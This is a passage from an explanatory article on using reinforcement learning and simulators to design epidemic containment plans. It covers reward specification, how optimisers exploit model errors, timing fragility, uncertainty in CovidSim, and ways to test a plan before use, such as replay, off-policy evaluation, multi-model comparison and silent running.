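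Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once further rounds of their method no longer change the policy, the policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the true goal. The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, compares every possible pair, and judges each epidemic by how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. The team calls this last assumption strong, and anyone who could reliably judge that would have little need for the program.

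The method seems to depend less on the quality of its reference policy than the penalties do, because it uses that policy only as a contrast. It matched or beat the rival methods even when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

### Starting from a written description

All of the methods so far begin with a formula that somebody has written. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) describes a way to build the formula from a written statement of the goal, without ever running the simulator.

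The method uses two copies of Google's Gemini 3 language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They discuss what people might want from the plan and which of those things the simulator can measure, then write a short program to calculate each one. For a lockdown plan, the quantities might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and the hospital's capacity. The stakeholder also guesses a likely range for each.

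The method then generates outcomes by picking random totals within those ranges. A judge chooses between two outcomes, which might be a low number of critical cases under a long strict lockdown and a higher number under looser rules. The two differ in at most two quantities, to make the choice easier. The method selects the pair that would best settle the remaining uncertainty about the weights, then repeats the process. The experiments with simulated judges used 1,000 choices from a judge who made no errors or 2,000 from one who did. In the experiments with written goals, a language model read the description and made the choices.

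The team ranked 500 simulated epidemics by the new formula and by the true one, and measured the agreement on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). One of the two pandemic goals favours strict and steady restrictions even when infections are low. The method scored 0.74 when given a description of this goal that a careful official might plausibly write, which means the two formulas put about 87% of pairs in the same order. A language model that wrote the formula directly from the same description scored 0.68. With a far more detailed description, based on the code of the true formula, the method scored 0.71 and the language model 0.58. These differences are modest, given the variation between runs.

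More detailed descriptions didn't reliably help the model that wrote formulas directly. The other pandemic goal balances restrictions against infections, which is closer to what most governments want. The model didn't write a well-aligned formula for that goal even when given the detailed description. A language model given a policy document may therefore not produce a usable goal.

The team measured agreement on rankings but skipped the most important test, which was to train policies on the new formulas, because training is slow and expensive. The 500 epidemics came from policies that were being trained on the true goal, so they contain few of the strange plans that a program might find by exploiting a flaw.

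### When the pathogen is new

Each of these methods replaces a complete formula with something easier to supply. The detectors and penalties need a sound reference policy, the penalties and max-min need a good estimate of the correlation, and repair needs reliable judges. In the first weeks of an outbreak of an unfamiliar disease, a government may have none of these.

Records from COVID-19 could provide a reference policy, but they describe responses to a virus that was much more dangerous to the old than to the young. If the next pathogen mainly killed children, a penalty for departing from past practice would push the plan towards school policies designed for a different disease. The number of people in intensive care tracked deaths reasonably well for a disease that killed slowly in hospital, but the correlation would be weak for one that killed quickly at home. Judges comparing simulated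 epidemics would see death tolls that depend on a guess about how lethal the disease is, so a confident choice could reflect a wrong forecast rather than a considered value.

Some of this work could happen before an outbreak. People can discuss the hard question of whether a month of closed schools is worth a given number of lives without knowing which pathogen comes next. The invented outcomes in the September 2026 method suit these discussions because they state the results directly and don't depend on an accurate simulator. The researchers haven't yet tried them on people, and they list as an open question whether stakeholders can reason sensibly about outcomes that might be physically impossible.

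## Why can a plan that succeeds in a simulator fail in the world?

Even if everyone agrees on the goal and the formula captures it perfectly, the plan can fail because the program learns what works in its simulator, and the real epidemic may behave differently. A small difference can be enough, because errors compound as the epidemic spreads.

A plan that succeeds in a simulator can fail in the world if the simulator underestimates transmission. Suppose a program relaxes restrictions until R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is 0.95 in its model. It has no reason to be stricter, because the modelled epidemic is already shrinking and tighter restrictions would lower its score. If true transmission is 10% higher than the model assumes, R is actually 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, and the epidemic grows.

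| Generations | New cases in the model | New cases in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 77% | 125% |
| 10 | 60% | 155% |
| 20 | 36% | 241% |

Starting from 1,000 new cases per generation, the model predicts about 12,200 further infections over the 20 generations, and about 32,800 occur.

The error does so much damage because the plan keeps R close to the threshold of 1. If the program had held R at 0.85 in the model, R would have been 0.935 in reality and cases would still have fallen. In the earlier SEIR example, that margin requires raising the restriction level from about 0.66 to 0.72. But when a program is scored only inside its model, a margin against the model's errors doesn't improve its score, so optimisation tends to remove it.

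A government would normally check the figures before 20 generations had passed. If each generation lasts five days, cases would be up 25% after 25 days when the model had predicted a 23% fall, and officials could tighten restrictions. *A simple criterion to design optimal non-pharmaceutical interventions for mitigating epidemic outbreaks* distinguishes between a fixed schedule, which is optimal only if the epidemic follows its predicted course, and a feedback rule, which bases each action on the current state of the epidemic. Most learned policies are feedback rules, which is an advantage. But they need good measurements, and *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* warns that the quality of surveillance data strongly limits how well anyone can track a changing epidemic. How much a learned rule tightens restrictions also depends on the same faulty model.

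### How a search finds the model's mistakes

When an official considers a single plan, the model's error is as likely to make it look too bad as too good. A program that searches many plans tends to pick one that the error makes look too good. Suppose that 100 plans would each lead to 10,000 infections, and that the model's predictions scatter around this figure with a standard deviation of 10%. On average, the lowest prediction would be about 7,500 infections, although that plan is no better than the others. With six plans it would be about 8,700, and with a million about 5,100. Similar plans share many of the same errors, so in practice a large search would understate infections by less than this, but it would still tend to understate them.

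Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, demonstrate it with a simulation of a real problem, matching refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no matching could beat random assignment. A standard method, which uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under other decisions, still reported employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22–75%. The simulation doesn't prove those gains were false, and one of the teams has since established gains without relying on a predictive model.

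A model that accurately predicts the results of past decisions can still be wrong about the unusual ones an optimiser selects, so the usual test against past data isn't enough. Evaluating the plan with a second model, trained on separate data, doesn't help if both models have the same bias. Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven decisions relied on a model to evaluate those decisions. Many containment studies don't even use a second model, and score a plan in the same simulator used to develop it.

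A model's errors are harmful when they reverse the order of two plans, making the worse one look better. If a model overestimates infections by 20% under every plan, the best plan still ranks first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. The paper proves that if a program can adjust its policy by arbitrarily small amounts, any model that distinguishes between policies but doesn't order them exactly as they rank in reality must reverse at least one pair.

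The two policies in the theorem might differ by a trivial amount, so the paper also gives a limit on how large a reversal can be. Suppose that each day's score lies between 0 and 1, and that the model's probability for any next-day outcome is off by at most one percentage point. If the total score covers about ten days, and one plan scores higher in the model while the other scores higher in reality, the two leads can't both exceed 0.83 points out of a possible 10. If the total covers about 100 days, as it effectively does with a discount of 0.99 per day, the limit rises to about 50 points out of 100. These are worst cases, but a containment plan has to cover months, and few epidemic models are accurate to one percentage point.

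*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) proposes using the model only in situations where its uncertainty is low. It shows that the program's possible overestimate of a plan depends on the model's worst error in the situations where the program relies on it. Like penalizing departures from past practice, this restriction prevents the program from recommending anything very different from what the data cover. A new variant may also take the epidemic outside the range of the data whichever plan is used, as Omicron did for *EpiWorld*'s learned simulator.

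### The cost of being a week late

An optimal plan that depends on exact timing can be fragile even when the model is correct. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) asked how a government that can restrict contact for only a limited time should minimize an epidemic's peak. They used an SIR model, which is an SEIR model without the exposed state. In their main example, R starts at 3, people are infectious for 14 days on average, and the government can restrict contact for 28 days.

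The 28-day plan proven to lower an epidemic's peak the most has two phases. The government waits while infections climb, then begins the first phase, restricting contact so that each infected person infects exactly one other on average while immunity builds up. In the second phase, it stops transmission completely for the remaining days. This cuts the peak from about 30% of the population infectious at once to under 15%. No government could follow the plan exactly, because it would have to adjust people's contacts continuously and know the true number of infections at every moment. But a single well-chosen level of restriction, kept in place for all 28 days, does nearly as well, and a complete shutdown for 28 days brings the peak to well under 20%.

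All these plans depend on starting at the right time. For the complete shutdown, the team's equations give the following peaks:

| Start of the 28-day shutdown | Peak share of people infectious |
|---|---|
| No shutdown | 30% |
| A week early | 23% |
| On time | 16% |
| A week late | 26% |

Starting a week late loses about two-thirds of the benefit, and starting a week early loses about half. Morris and colleagues write that a week's delay leaves the peak "barely reduced", which slightly overstates the loss, but the loss is still severe for a one-week error. This is because infections are rising steeply at the best time to start. About 8% of people are infectious a week before that time and 26% a week after it.

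A shutdown that starts too early is also easier to correct than one that starts too late. The higher peak comes afterwards, as a second wave, so the government has time to expand hospitals or impose new restrictions. When a shutdown starts too late, the peak has already arrived. Even the perfectly timed plan produces a second wave as high as the first, so an official who rejected any plan that let infections return would reject the best one.

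The team's more robust plan adds a mild measure that lasts for the whole epidemic. On its own, cutting transmission by 25% throughout lowers the peak to about 20%. That is a few percentage points higher than with a perfectly timed 28-day plan, but lower than with a complete shutdown that starts a week early or late. Combining the mild measure with a short, strong one makes errors in timing less harmful.

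The drawback of this robustness is larger than those few points, because the mild measure stays in force for months longer than the 28-day plan. The study limits how long strong restrictions can last but applies no other penalty to them, so it can't determine whether the extra protection is worth months of mild restrictions. *Control of SIR Epidemics* (2024) instead sets bounds on the possible errors and always plans for the worst case within them. This leads to more isolation than necessary whenever actual conditions are milder, and it protects people only if the bounds are right.

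Morris and colleagues used a simple model that assumes perfect knowledge of the disease and a population that mixes evenly. This simplicity helps their argument, because the fragility comes from exponential growth, which more detailed models also have.

Simple equations can also mislead when very few people are infected. In an SEIR model, the number of infectious people can fall to a fraction of one person and then grow again. A real outbreak with three cases may die out by chance, or one of the three may infect many people in a crowded room. In *Optimal control prevents itself from eradicating stochastic disease epidemics*, Russell and Cunniffe (2025) took plans optimised in a model without chance and tested them in one that included it. As their title indicates, the optimised plans hindered eradication of the disease.

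### CovidSim and its 940 inputs

CovidSim is an agent-based model from Imperial College London. Its results, published in March 2020, helped shift the British government from letting immunity build up to suppressing the virus. A team of computational scientists later measured how much its predictions depended on uncertain inputs.

The code has 940 input parameters, though its early COVID-19 simulations didn't use many of them, such as those for vaccination. With advice from the Imperial developers, the team explored 60 parameters and narrowed them to the 19 that mattered most. They then ran the code 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, varying the 19 inputs within plausible ranges. In both scenarios, schools closed and social distancing began when weekly intensive-care admissions rose above one threshold, and both measures ended when admissions fell below another.

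Three inputs dominated the results:

- the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious
- the effect of social distancing on people's contacts
- the delay before people with symptoms isolated

Together, the three accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one. Two of them describe how well the measures work, which is especially hard to know before a government has tried those measures.

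The inputs' standard deviations averaged about 20% of their means. For predicted deaths, the figure was 61% in the stricter scenario and 39% in the looser one, so the model amplified the uncertainty about threefold and twofold, respectively. Part of the threefold increase comes from many uncertainties adding up, because it compares the effect of varying 19 inputs together with the average variation in just one. It also depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, some of which were matters of judgement.

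For the stricter scenario, the original Imperial report predicted 8,700 deaths. The average across the new runs was roughly double that, and some unlikely outcomes were five or six times as high. For the looser scenario, a single standard run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other plausible inputs reached that number in less than 200. An official who saw only the standard run would not have known that deaths could rise that quickly.

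Even the wider ranges did not match Britain's recorded deaths well. The simulated epidemic took off too slowly in both scenarios, which suggests that the real one began earlier than the model assumed. A wide range of predictions can therefore still miss the real outcome, because it covers only the uncertainties that the modellers chose to vary.

The team argued that officials should see a distribution of outcomes with every prediction, as weather forecasters provide. They didn't conclude that governments should ignore CovidSim. They also noted that the Imperial report did not claim to predict the death toll accurately. Its main message was that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. An error of a factor of two or three in predicted deaths doesn't overturn that message, but it could easily change the best admissions threshold for reopening schools,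 which is the kind of detail an optimising program would search for.

### People respond to the epidemic and to the plan

People grow cautious when cases rise and relax when cases fall, without waiting for orders, as they do in one version of the simulated mayor's city. If a model leaves this out, its estimate of what the government's measures achieved will include changes that people made on their own.

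Suppose that R is 2 in normal life and falls to 0.9 after a stay-at-home order. A model fitted to these figures might represent the order as multiplying R by 0.45, when in fact the order multiplied it by 0.6 and fear of the virus multiplied it by another 0.75. Months later, cases start to rise again from a low level, when few people are afraid, and the government issues the same order. The model predicts that R will fall to 0.9, but it falls only to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the epidemic keeps growing.

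People also respond to the plan itself. If a city announces that it will lock down at 500 cases a day, residents may rush to shops and family gatherings when the count reaches 450, or avoid getting tested. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic policy in 1976. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* summarises his point as saying that a rule derived from an estimated model can fail when people adapt to it. Past data can't show this reaction if no government has tried the rule.

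Most of the systems that Bolshov and Chumachenko reviewed treat compliance as fixed or as a psychological penalty in the reward function. Of the two exceptions they name, one makes public cooperation depend on the supply of necessities, and the other keeps a running total of past restrictions to represent fatigue. Chen and Zilka leave non-compliance out of their simulator and describe it as a matter of calibration, provided it has no strong pattern over time. That condition is unlikely to hold in a long epidemic, because people tire of restrictions.

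### Measures that arrived together

In spring 2020 many governments closed schools, offices and restaurants within days of each other, so their records show the combined effect of the closures but little about the effect of each one.

Suppose that closing schools and offices together cuts R from 2 to 0.72, multiplying it by 0.36. School closure might account for most of this, with a factor of 0.45 for schools and 0.8 for offices, or the factors might be the other way round. Both explanations fit the data equally well. If a program proposes to reopen offices and keep schools shut, R will be 0.9 under the first explanation and 1.6 under the second.

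An optimiser makes this ambiguity more dangerous. If the model overestimates how well a cheap measure works, plans that rely on that measure will score well, and the optimiser will tend to choose them.

Comparing places that adopted the same measures in a different order can help to separate the effects, but those places may differ in other ways too. The alternative is to treat a group of measures as one. Chen and Zilka averaged 24 indicators of government policy from 176 countries within four categories, so their simulator has a single closure setting for schools, workplaces and public transport. It therefore can't separate the effect of closing offices from that of closing schools. Bolshov and Chumachenko point out that new variants and spontaneous changes in behaviour also affect outcomes, so it may be hard for a program to determine whether its own action caused a fall in transmission.

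### A new variant or a different disease

A model fitted to one virus can become wrong within weeks when a more transmissible variant arrives. In the earlier SEIR example, a restriction level of 0.66 holds R at about 0.95. If a variant raises the starting R from 2 to 3, the same restrictions leave R above 1.4, and the government needs a level of at least 0.83 to stop growth. If the starting R is above 5, even full restrictions can't stop growth, because in this example they cut transmission by only 80%.

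Researchers usually check for this by changing R in the simulator, but the range they try matters. One study in Bolshov and Chumachenko's review tested starting values from 7.5 to 8.5. That is about 6% either side of the midpoint, less than the 10% error in the worked example. Another study gives much stronger evidence, reporting that its method still worked with values from 2.0 to 6.5 and different levels of compliance.

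A different disease may need a different kind of plan. When Chen and Zilka gave their simulator the characteristics of polio, the economic impact of the learned plan was three times as high as for COVID-19. For influenza it was about half as high, and the plan relied mainly on mild quarantine. They had no outbreak data to check either version against.

Updating the model during the epidemic helps with gradual changes. In *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025) re-estimated their model from England's daily intensive-care figures and chose one of four levels of restriction every ten days. Over 300 simulated days, their two methods put much less strain on intensive care than the government's actual measures had. But to estimate what would have happened under restrictions that England never imposed,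 the team used the same epidemic model, fitted to the full record. The test could therefore show whether the methods coped with uncertain parameters, but it couldn't reveal a flaw in the model's structure, because anything missing from the model was also missing from the test.

### Why use models at all?

A model can predict the wrong numbers and still rank plans correctly. Chen and Zilka defend their simulator on these grounds, although its total case counts were off by 29% for the United Kingdom and 91% for the United States. Their error measure also compares only totals, so a simulated epidemic could peak in the wrong month and still get a perfect score. This is a serious flaw when testing plans that depend on timing.

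This defence is stronger when the options differ more. In the SEIR example, R is 2 with no action and 0.4 with full restriction. Raising transmission by 10% changes these to 2.2 and 0.44, which wouldn't change anyone's choice. But plans that hold R at 0.95 and 0.85 both control the epidemic in the model, and the same 10% error would push the first above 1, making it fail. Models are therefore more reliable for choosing among a few very different plans than for finding the best of a million similar ones, which is what an optimising program does.

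Adding detail to the model doesn't necessarily help. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* compares a simple model with one that has extra parameters for transmission. When those parameters were varied within a reasonable range, the complex model's predictions differed from each other by more than their average differed from the simple model's prediction. The paper concludes that the added complexity has little benefit for setting policy and makes the model harder for officials to understand. That argument is weaker for questions a simple model can't represent, such as whether to close schools or offices.

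Officials who reject models still have to make assumptions. In summer 2020, Cornell University had to decide whether to bring students back to campus before anyone had accurately measured how the virus spread among college students. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes how Cornell's modellers set a plausible range for each unknown and ran 2,000 combinations to find which unknowns mattered most. Predicting infections under online teaching required four additional parameters, so choosing that option would not have avoided the uncertainty. Without a model, the university's leaders would still have been guessing at these quantities, but nobody could have checked the guesses or tried different ones.

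## How can a plan be tested before anyone acts on it?

An unused containment plan can't be scored against later hospital admissions the way a forecast can, because those admissions depend on what the government did instead. Suppose a program recommends closing schools, the government keeps them open, and admissions rise by 30%. The data can't show whether closing the schools would have held the rise to 10% or to 28%. Tests of a plan differ mainly in how they estimate that missing outcome.

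### How forecasters check their work

Each week, dozens of teams send the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub their predictions of new hospital admissions in 52 states and territories, for the current week and the next three. Each prediction gives a range of possible numbers with their probabilities. The hub's scoring formula adds penalties for ranges that are too wide or miss the outcome, so lower scores are better. The hub also combines the predictions into an ensemble, which is the benchmark for judging each team's predictions.

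*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites forecasting software to improve its score. The team tested it on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, using data available in May 2025. Its average score was 26, compared with 29 for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble (lower is better).

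*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) traced virtually all of this 11% improvement to hindsight. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, and the Google system had used the corrected ones. The system and the ensemble performed equally well when a state's most recent figure was later revised by 1% or less, but the system's score was 31% better when the revision exceeded 25%.

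A live test in the 2025–26 season avoided the problem by having a revised version of the system submit its forecasts in real time. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that the revised system matched or beat the official ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. Because the method had changed between the two seasons, this result doesn't confirm the earlier 11% figure.

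### Replaying a past epidemic

A replay, or backtest, starts the program at a past date and compares its choices with what governments did. A fair replay has to use the figures as they stood on each date, because corrected data can mislead here too. Suppose officials saw 400 cases one week, and late reports raised the figure to 600. A plan that closes schools at 500 cases would close them in a replay that used the corrected figure, but would have left them open at the time.

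Even with the right data, historical records can't show how well a plan would work if it differs from what was done in the past, so the plan has to be tested in a simulator. Most of the studies that Bolshov and Chumachenko reviewed validated their simulators by reproducing past epidemic curves or by comparing them with standard models. These checks test the simulator only under the measures governments used, so they don't show whether it would be accurate under the plan.

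Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, propose testing a plan first by replay and then in a simulator. They trained a reinforcement-learning program on COVID-19 records from 186 countries, then compared its choices with governments' on data it had not seen. Each week, the program chose one of three levels of lockdown and one of three levels of travel restriction. After 100 weeks, its total score was about 12.5, compared with 9.5 for governments. The score adds up changes in infections, deaths and recoveries as percentages of the population.

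The program suspended flights 98% of the time and never ordered a national lockdown. Governments took no action 57% of the time, which the program almost never did. The program and the governments therefore disagreed more than half the time, and the records contain no outcomes for the program's choices in those cases.

Its avoidance of lockdowns is also suspicious, because the score includes no penalty for restrictions. It may avoid them because governments imposed lockdowns when epidemics were already severe, so lockdowns are linked with bad outcomes in the records. Oddly, the score also gives a rise in deaths half the weight of an equal rise in infections, and it gives credit for recoveries, even though people must be infected before they can recover.

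For the simulator stage, the team trained the program from scratch in an SEIR-type model and compared its early attempts with its later ones, which showed that it could learn in that simulator. Running the finished policy from the replay unchanged in the simulator would have tested that policy better. The team acknowledges the risk of circularity, and also that the program learned from complete records while governments faced a new disease.

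### Estimating a plan's value from past decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would have done from records of decisions made under an old one. In its basic form it needs no simulator. It gives more weight to histories in which past decision-makers happened to do what the new policy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the standard method, importance weighting. For N histories with outcomes R₁ to R_N, the estimated value of the new policy is

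V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

and the weight of each history is

w = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (p_T/q_T)

Here p₁ is the probability that the new policy would have taken the action recorded at the first decision, and q₁ is the probability that past decision-makers would have taken it in the same situation. The later terms are the corresponding probabilities for later decisions.

Suppose a history contains two decisions, and the plan would certainly have prescribed the choice the government made each time. If governments in those situations made that choice half the time, the weight is (1/0.5) × (1/0.5) = 4, so this history counts for itself and for three others in which governments chose differently. If the plan would have prescribed a different choice even once, one of the numerators would be zero, and so would the history's weight.

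With enough histories and correct probabilities, the estimate is right on average. But few histories match the plan through a long series of decisions. If past governments would have matched the plan's choice 30% of the time, the chance of ten matching weekly decisions is 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000. With ten separate ten-week histories from each of 200 countries, the chance of finding even one match would be only about 1%. A match would have a weight of about 170,000, so chance events in one country would determine the result. Even with 90% agreement each week, only about one year-long history in 240 would match throughout.

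Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their program chose among 25 combinations of treatment every four hours. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatment it recommended. Those patients were unusual because they had short stays, averaging about 15 hours compared with about 52 for all patients. A shorter stay involves fewer treatment decisions that could differ from the program's recommendations.

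One version of the estimator gave the highest rating to a policy of never treating anyone, because the patients doctors left untreated were less ill. Similarly, countries that imposed no restrictions because they had few cases would make inaction look good.

Adding a model of patients' outcomes makes the estimate less variable but introduces the model's errors. In the sepsis data, the model-based estimate implied that nobody would die, although 21% of the patients had died.

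A simpler check, comparing deaths by how closely patients' doses matched the program's advice, was no better. Deaths were lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the advice, but the pattern was much the same when the researchers replaced the advice with random doses or no treatment at all. We should be equally suspicious of a chart showing that the countries closest to a containment plan had the fewest deaths.

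*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), by the developers of another sepsis program, accepts this limit. It says that "little inference can be drawn" where the program and the doctors differ.

The method is even harder to apply to epidemics. Nobody knows the probabilities q for a government, so researchers have to estimate them. If ministers locked down after a private warning from hospitals, the data may not include that reason. Countries also infect one another, so their histories aren't independent. The method is more useful for small changes to existing practice, such as closing schools slightly earlier. Gottesman and colleagues advise sticking to actions that decision-makers have often taken, and checking the effective sample size, which is the number of histories that contribute to the estimate.

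### Running the plan in other teams' simulators

A plan can be tested in a simulator built independently of the one that trained it. The plan may depend on quirks of the original simulator, which the second is unlikely to share. According to *EpiWorld*, policies that deep reinforcement learning finds in simulated epidemics transfer poorly to other diseases or periods, so many plans might fail this test.

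The best example of a comparison across teams used plans written by people. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023), 16 teams with 17 models compared four ways of reopening non-essential workplaces. The setting was a typical US county of about 100,000 people, from 15 May to 15 November 2020, with schools closed throughout. Each team estimated infections, deaths, peak hospitalisations, the chance of a new outbreak and the number of days workplaces would stay closed. The organisers gave every team equal weight in the combined results.

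| When workplaces reopen | Infections compared with reopening at once | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Not within the six months | 82% fewer | 184 |
| When cases fall to 5% of their peak | 66% fewer | 129 |
| Two weeks after the peak | 46% fewer | 96 |
| At once | – | 0 |

The teams submitted results, discussed them anonymously with an independent facilitator, and then submitted again. During the discussion, they found that they had counted "days closed" from different starting dates. They also found that several models never met one reopening rule, which required cases to fall to 1% of the peak, so the organisers changed the threshold to 5%. A single team testing its own plan could easily miss such problems.

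The models ranked the four plans in mostly the same order, but their estimates of the number of infections varied widely. The similar rankings are encouraging and surprised the researchers, but the plans differed mainly in how long workplaces stayed closed, so most epidemic models would rank them the same way. Comparing two learned plans that close workplaces for the same number of days but at different times would be a harder test.

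The range of outcomes also mattered. Staying closed and reopening two weeks after the peak led to similar median hospital peaks, but reopening raised the chance of needing more than the county's 200 beds from 11% to 34%.

Shea and colleagues later found 84 similar counties that had kept stay-at-home orders in place. The median death toll in those counties was 48. The combined projection had a median of 73, and the middle half of its values ran from 12 to 228. This comparison checks the projection for one plan, but not the predicted difference between plans. The final results also arrived too late, in mid-July, two months after the reopening date they were meant to inform.

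A comparison of simulators is fair only if they all start from the same epidemic. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* reports that four of the simulators in the Cumbrian foot-and-mouth study did so.

### What the Scenario Modeling Hub could check

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has a much longer record. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it published 14 rounds of projections, each with four to nine teams and usually four scenarios. The scenarios might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) scored the projections using the scenarios that came closest to reality.

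Combining the models into an ensemble made the projected ranges much more reliable. Ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained about 79% for the ensemble and only about 42% for a typical single model. But unexpected variants invalidated the assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds, after 22 weeks on average. The ensemble also correctly identified only 24% of the periods when cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising, which is when containment measures are most needed.

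Three rounds included scenarios about non-pharmaceutical interventions, but the team lacked the data to check the assumptions in those scenarios. It also did not test whether the hub had correctly predicted the difference between using a measure and not using it. Howerton and colleagues point out that this difference is what matters when deciding on an intervention. A hub's good forecasting record therefore does not show how well it ranks plans.

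### Trying to make the plan fail

A stress test runs the plan under unfavorable conditions. In the earlier SEIR example, full restriction cuts transmission by 80% and brings R from 2 to 0.4. If only 60% of people comply and the effect shrinks in proportion, transmission falls by 48%, R is 1.04, and the epidemic grows even under the strictest measure available. Compliance must exceed 62.5% for that measure to bring R below 1, and officials would learn more from this threshold than from a statement that the plan passed.

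Testers can check how a plan copes with missing data in the same way. If a rule tightens restrictions when 0.1% of people are infectious, but tests miss half of them, restrictions will tighten only at 0.2%. If infections double every 12 days, that is 12 days late. Testers should combine such failures, because a late start leaves less room for poor compliance. They should also change the structure of the model, as Wan and colleagues did when they switched their simulated epidemic from an SIR-type to an SEIR-type model.

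*Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues, 2025) compared eight versions of two learning algorithms in a simulated community of 1,000 people. Some versions allowed for imprecise infection counts, or for lockdowns that did not start exactly as ordered. The ranking depended heavily on the setting. An algorithm called TD3 ranked first when 80% of people could get a high-quality mask, and sixth when only 10% could.

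The same study proposes judging algorithms by epidemiological results as well as by reward. One measure is how often a test sequence ended with less than 5% of people mildly infected, less than 5% in hospital and less than 5% of households in severe financial trouble. Two algorithms with similar rewards can differ widely on this measure. When masks were plentiful, TD3's median test reward was only 3% below DDPG's, but TD3 reached this state in 35% of its test sequences and DDPG in all of them.

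The researchers then lost much of that benefit by averaging. Their final ranking combines five measures, two of which raise a method's score for exploring many situations during training, so TD3 still came first. Their definition of a "good" state is also generous, allowing up to 5% of people to be in hospital when the highest national bed supply they cite is enough for 1.43%. Epidemiological measures are easier to judge than a reward, but health officials need to help set the cut-offs.

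Experts can also look for failures that no formula measures. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their sepsis programs tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which made little clinical sense. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died. With almost no records of untreated patients for comparison, the programs favoured minimal treatment.

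Outside experts can test a containment plan by trying to make it fail. An epidemiologist might give it data from a Christmas week, when reporting is unreliable, to see whether it reopens schools because cases seem to have fallen. This test is realistic, since the forecasts for 28 December 2024 alone accounted for 28% of the Google system's apparent lead over the ensemble. A head teacher might find different problems, such as a closure order that arrives on a Sunday night. None of the validation methods that Bolshov and Chumachenko list for their thirteen studies involves this kind of test. It can prove that a plan has a flaw, but finding none is weak evidence that the plan is sound, especially if the experts had little time or couldn't run the simulator themselves.

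### Running it silently beside officials

In silent running, the program receives live data during a real epidemic and records what it would do, while officials make their decisions without seeing its advice. This is the closest equivalent to the live forecasting season. The program can't benefit from hindsight, because the corrected data don't exist yet. The test also exposes practical faults, such as a data feed that stops or a recommendation that arrives after the weekly meeting.

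Silent running cannot show what would have happened under the program's plan, but it does allow a fair test of the program's simulator. Each week the simulator can predict hospital admissions under the measures officials actually chose, and the true figure is available soon afterwards. If these predictions are poor, there is little reason to trust the simulator about other measures. Even if they are good, it could still be wrong about measures that nobody has used.

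Reviewers can learn most from the weeks when the program's recommendations differ from officials' decisions. If the program recommends closing schools two weeks before officials do, reviewers can check whether it detected real growth in infections or reacted to noise in the data. They can only estimate how many infections an earlier closure would have prevented.

Silent running also takes time while an epidemic is growing, so health agencies could do some of it in advance, during ordinary influenza seasons. That would test the software and the data feeds, but not lockdowns, which governments don't normally use against seasonal influenza. Much of the infrastructure already exists. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software for running forecast and scenario hubs, which could probably have allowed the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to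 start earlier. Similar software could archive dated recommendations, so that nobody could revise them after the outcome was known.

### Introducing it in random order

The only way to observe what a plan does is to use it somewhere. A government can limit the risk by starting with a few districts, but if officials choose them, those districts may differ from the others in ways that affect the epidemic. Choosing at random removes that bias. The government can extend the plan to every district in stages, using a lottery to set the order, and compare the districts that have adopted it with those still waiting.

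Random assignment also makes importance weighting more reliable, because the lottery fixes the probabilities q in advance. If the lottery gives two options an equal chance, researchers don't have to guess why a district got one and not the other.

The main difficulty is the number of districts needed. Suppose the plan cuts infections by 20%, and that infections vary between districts with a standard deviation of half the average. A standard calculation that treats districts as independent gives about 100 districts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. But people travel between districts. If the plan also prevents infections in neighbouring districts, the comparison will understate its benefit. If it relaxes restrictions and cases spread to neighbouring districts, the comparison may make it look better than it is. Using larger and more isolated regions reduces this problem,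 but there are fewer of them.

Assigning lockdowns by lottery is also hard to justify if officials believe one option would save more lives. A trial is easier to defend when they are unsure which of two acceptable options is better, such as reopening schools this week or next. The trial would need a rule for stopping early if one group did much worse, and its result would apply to that one decision for that pathogen, not to the whole plan.

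### What a test report should contain

Whoever has to approve a plan needs results in units they can judge. A test report should therefore give deaths, hospital admissions and days of closure separately, with the range across runs as well as the average. It should also include:
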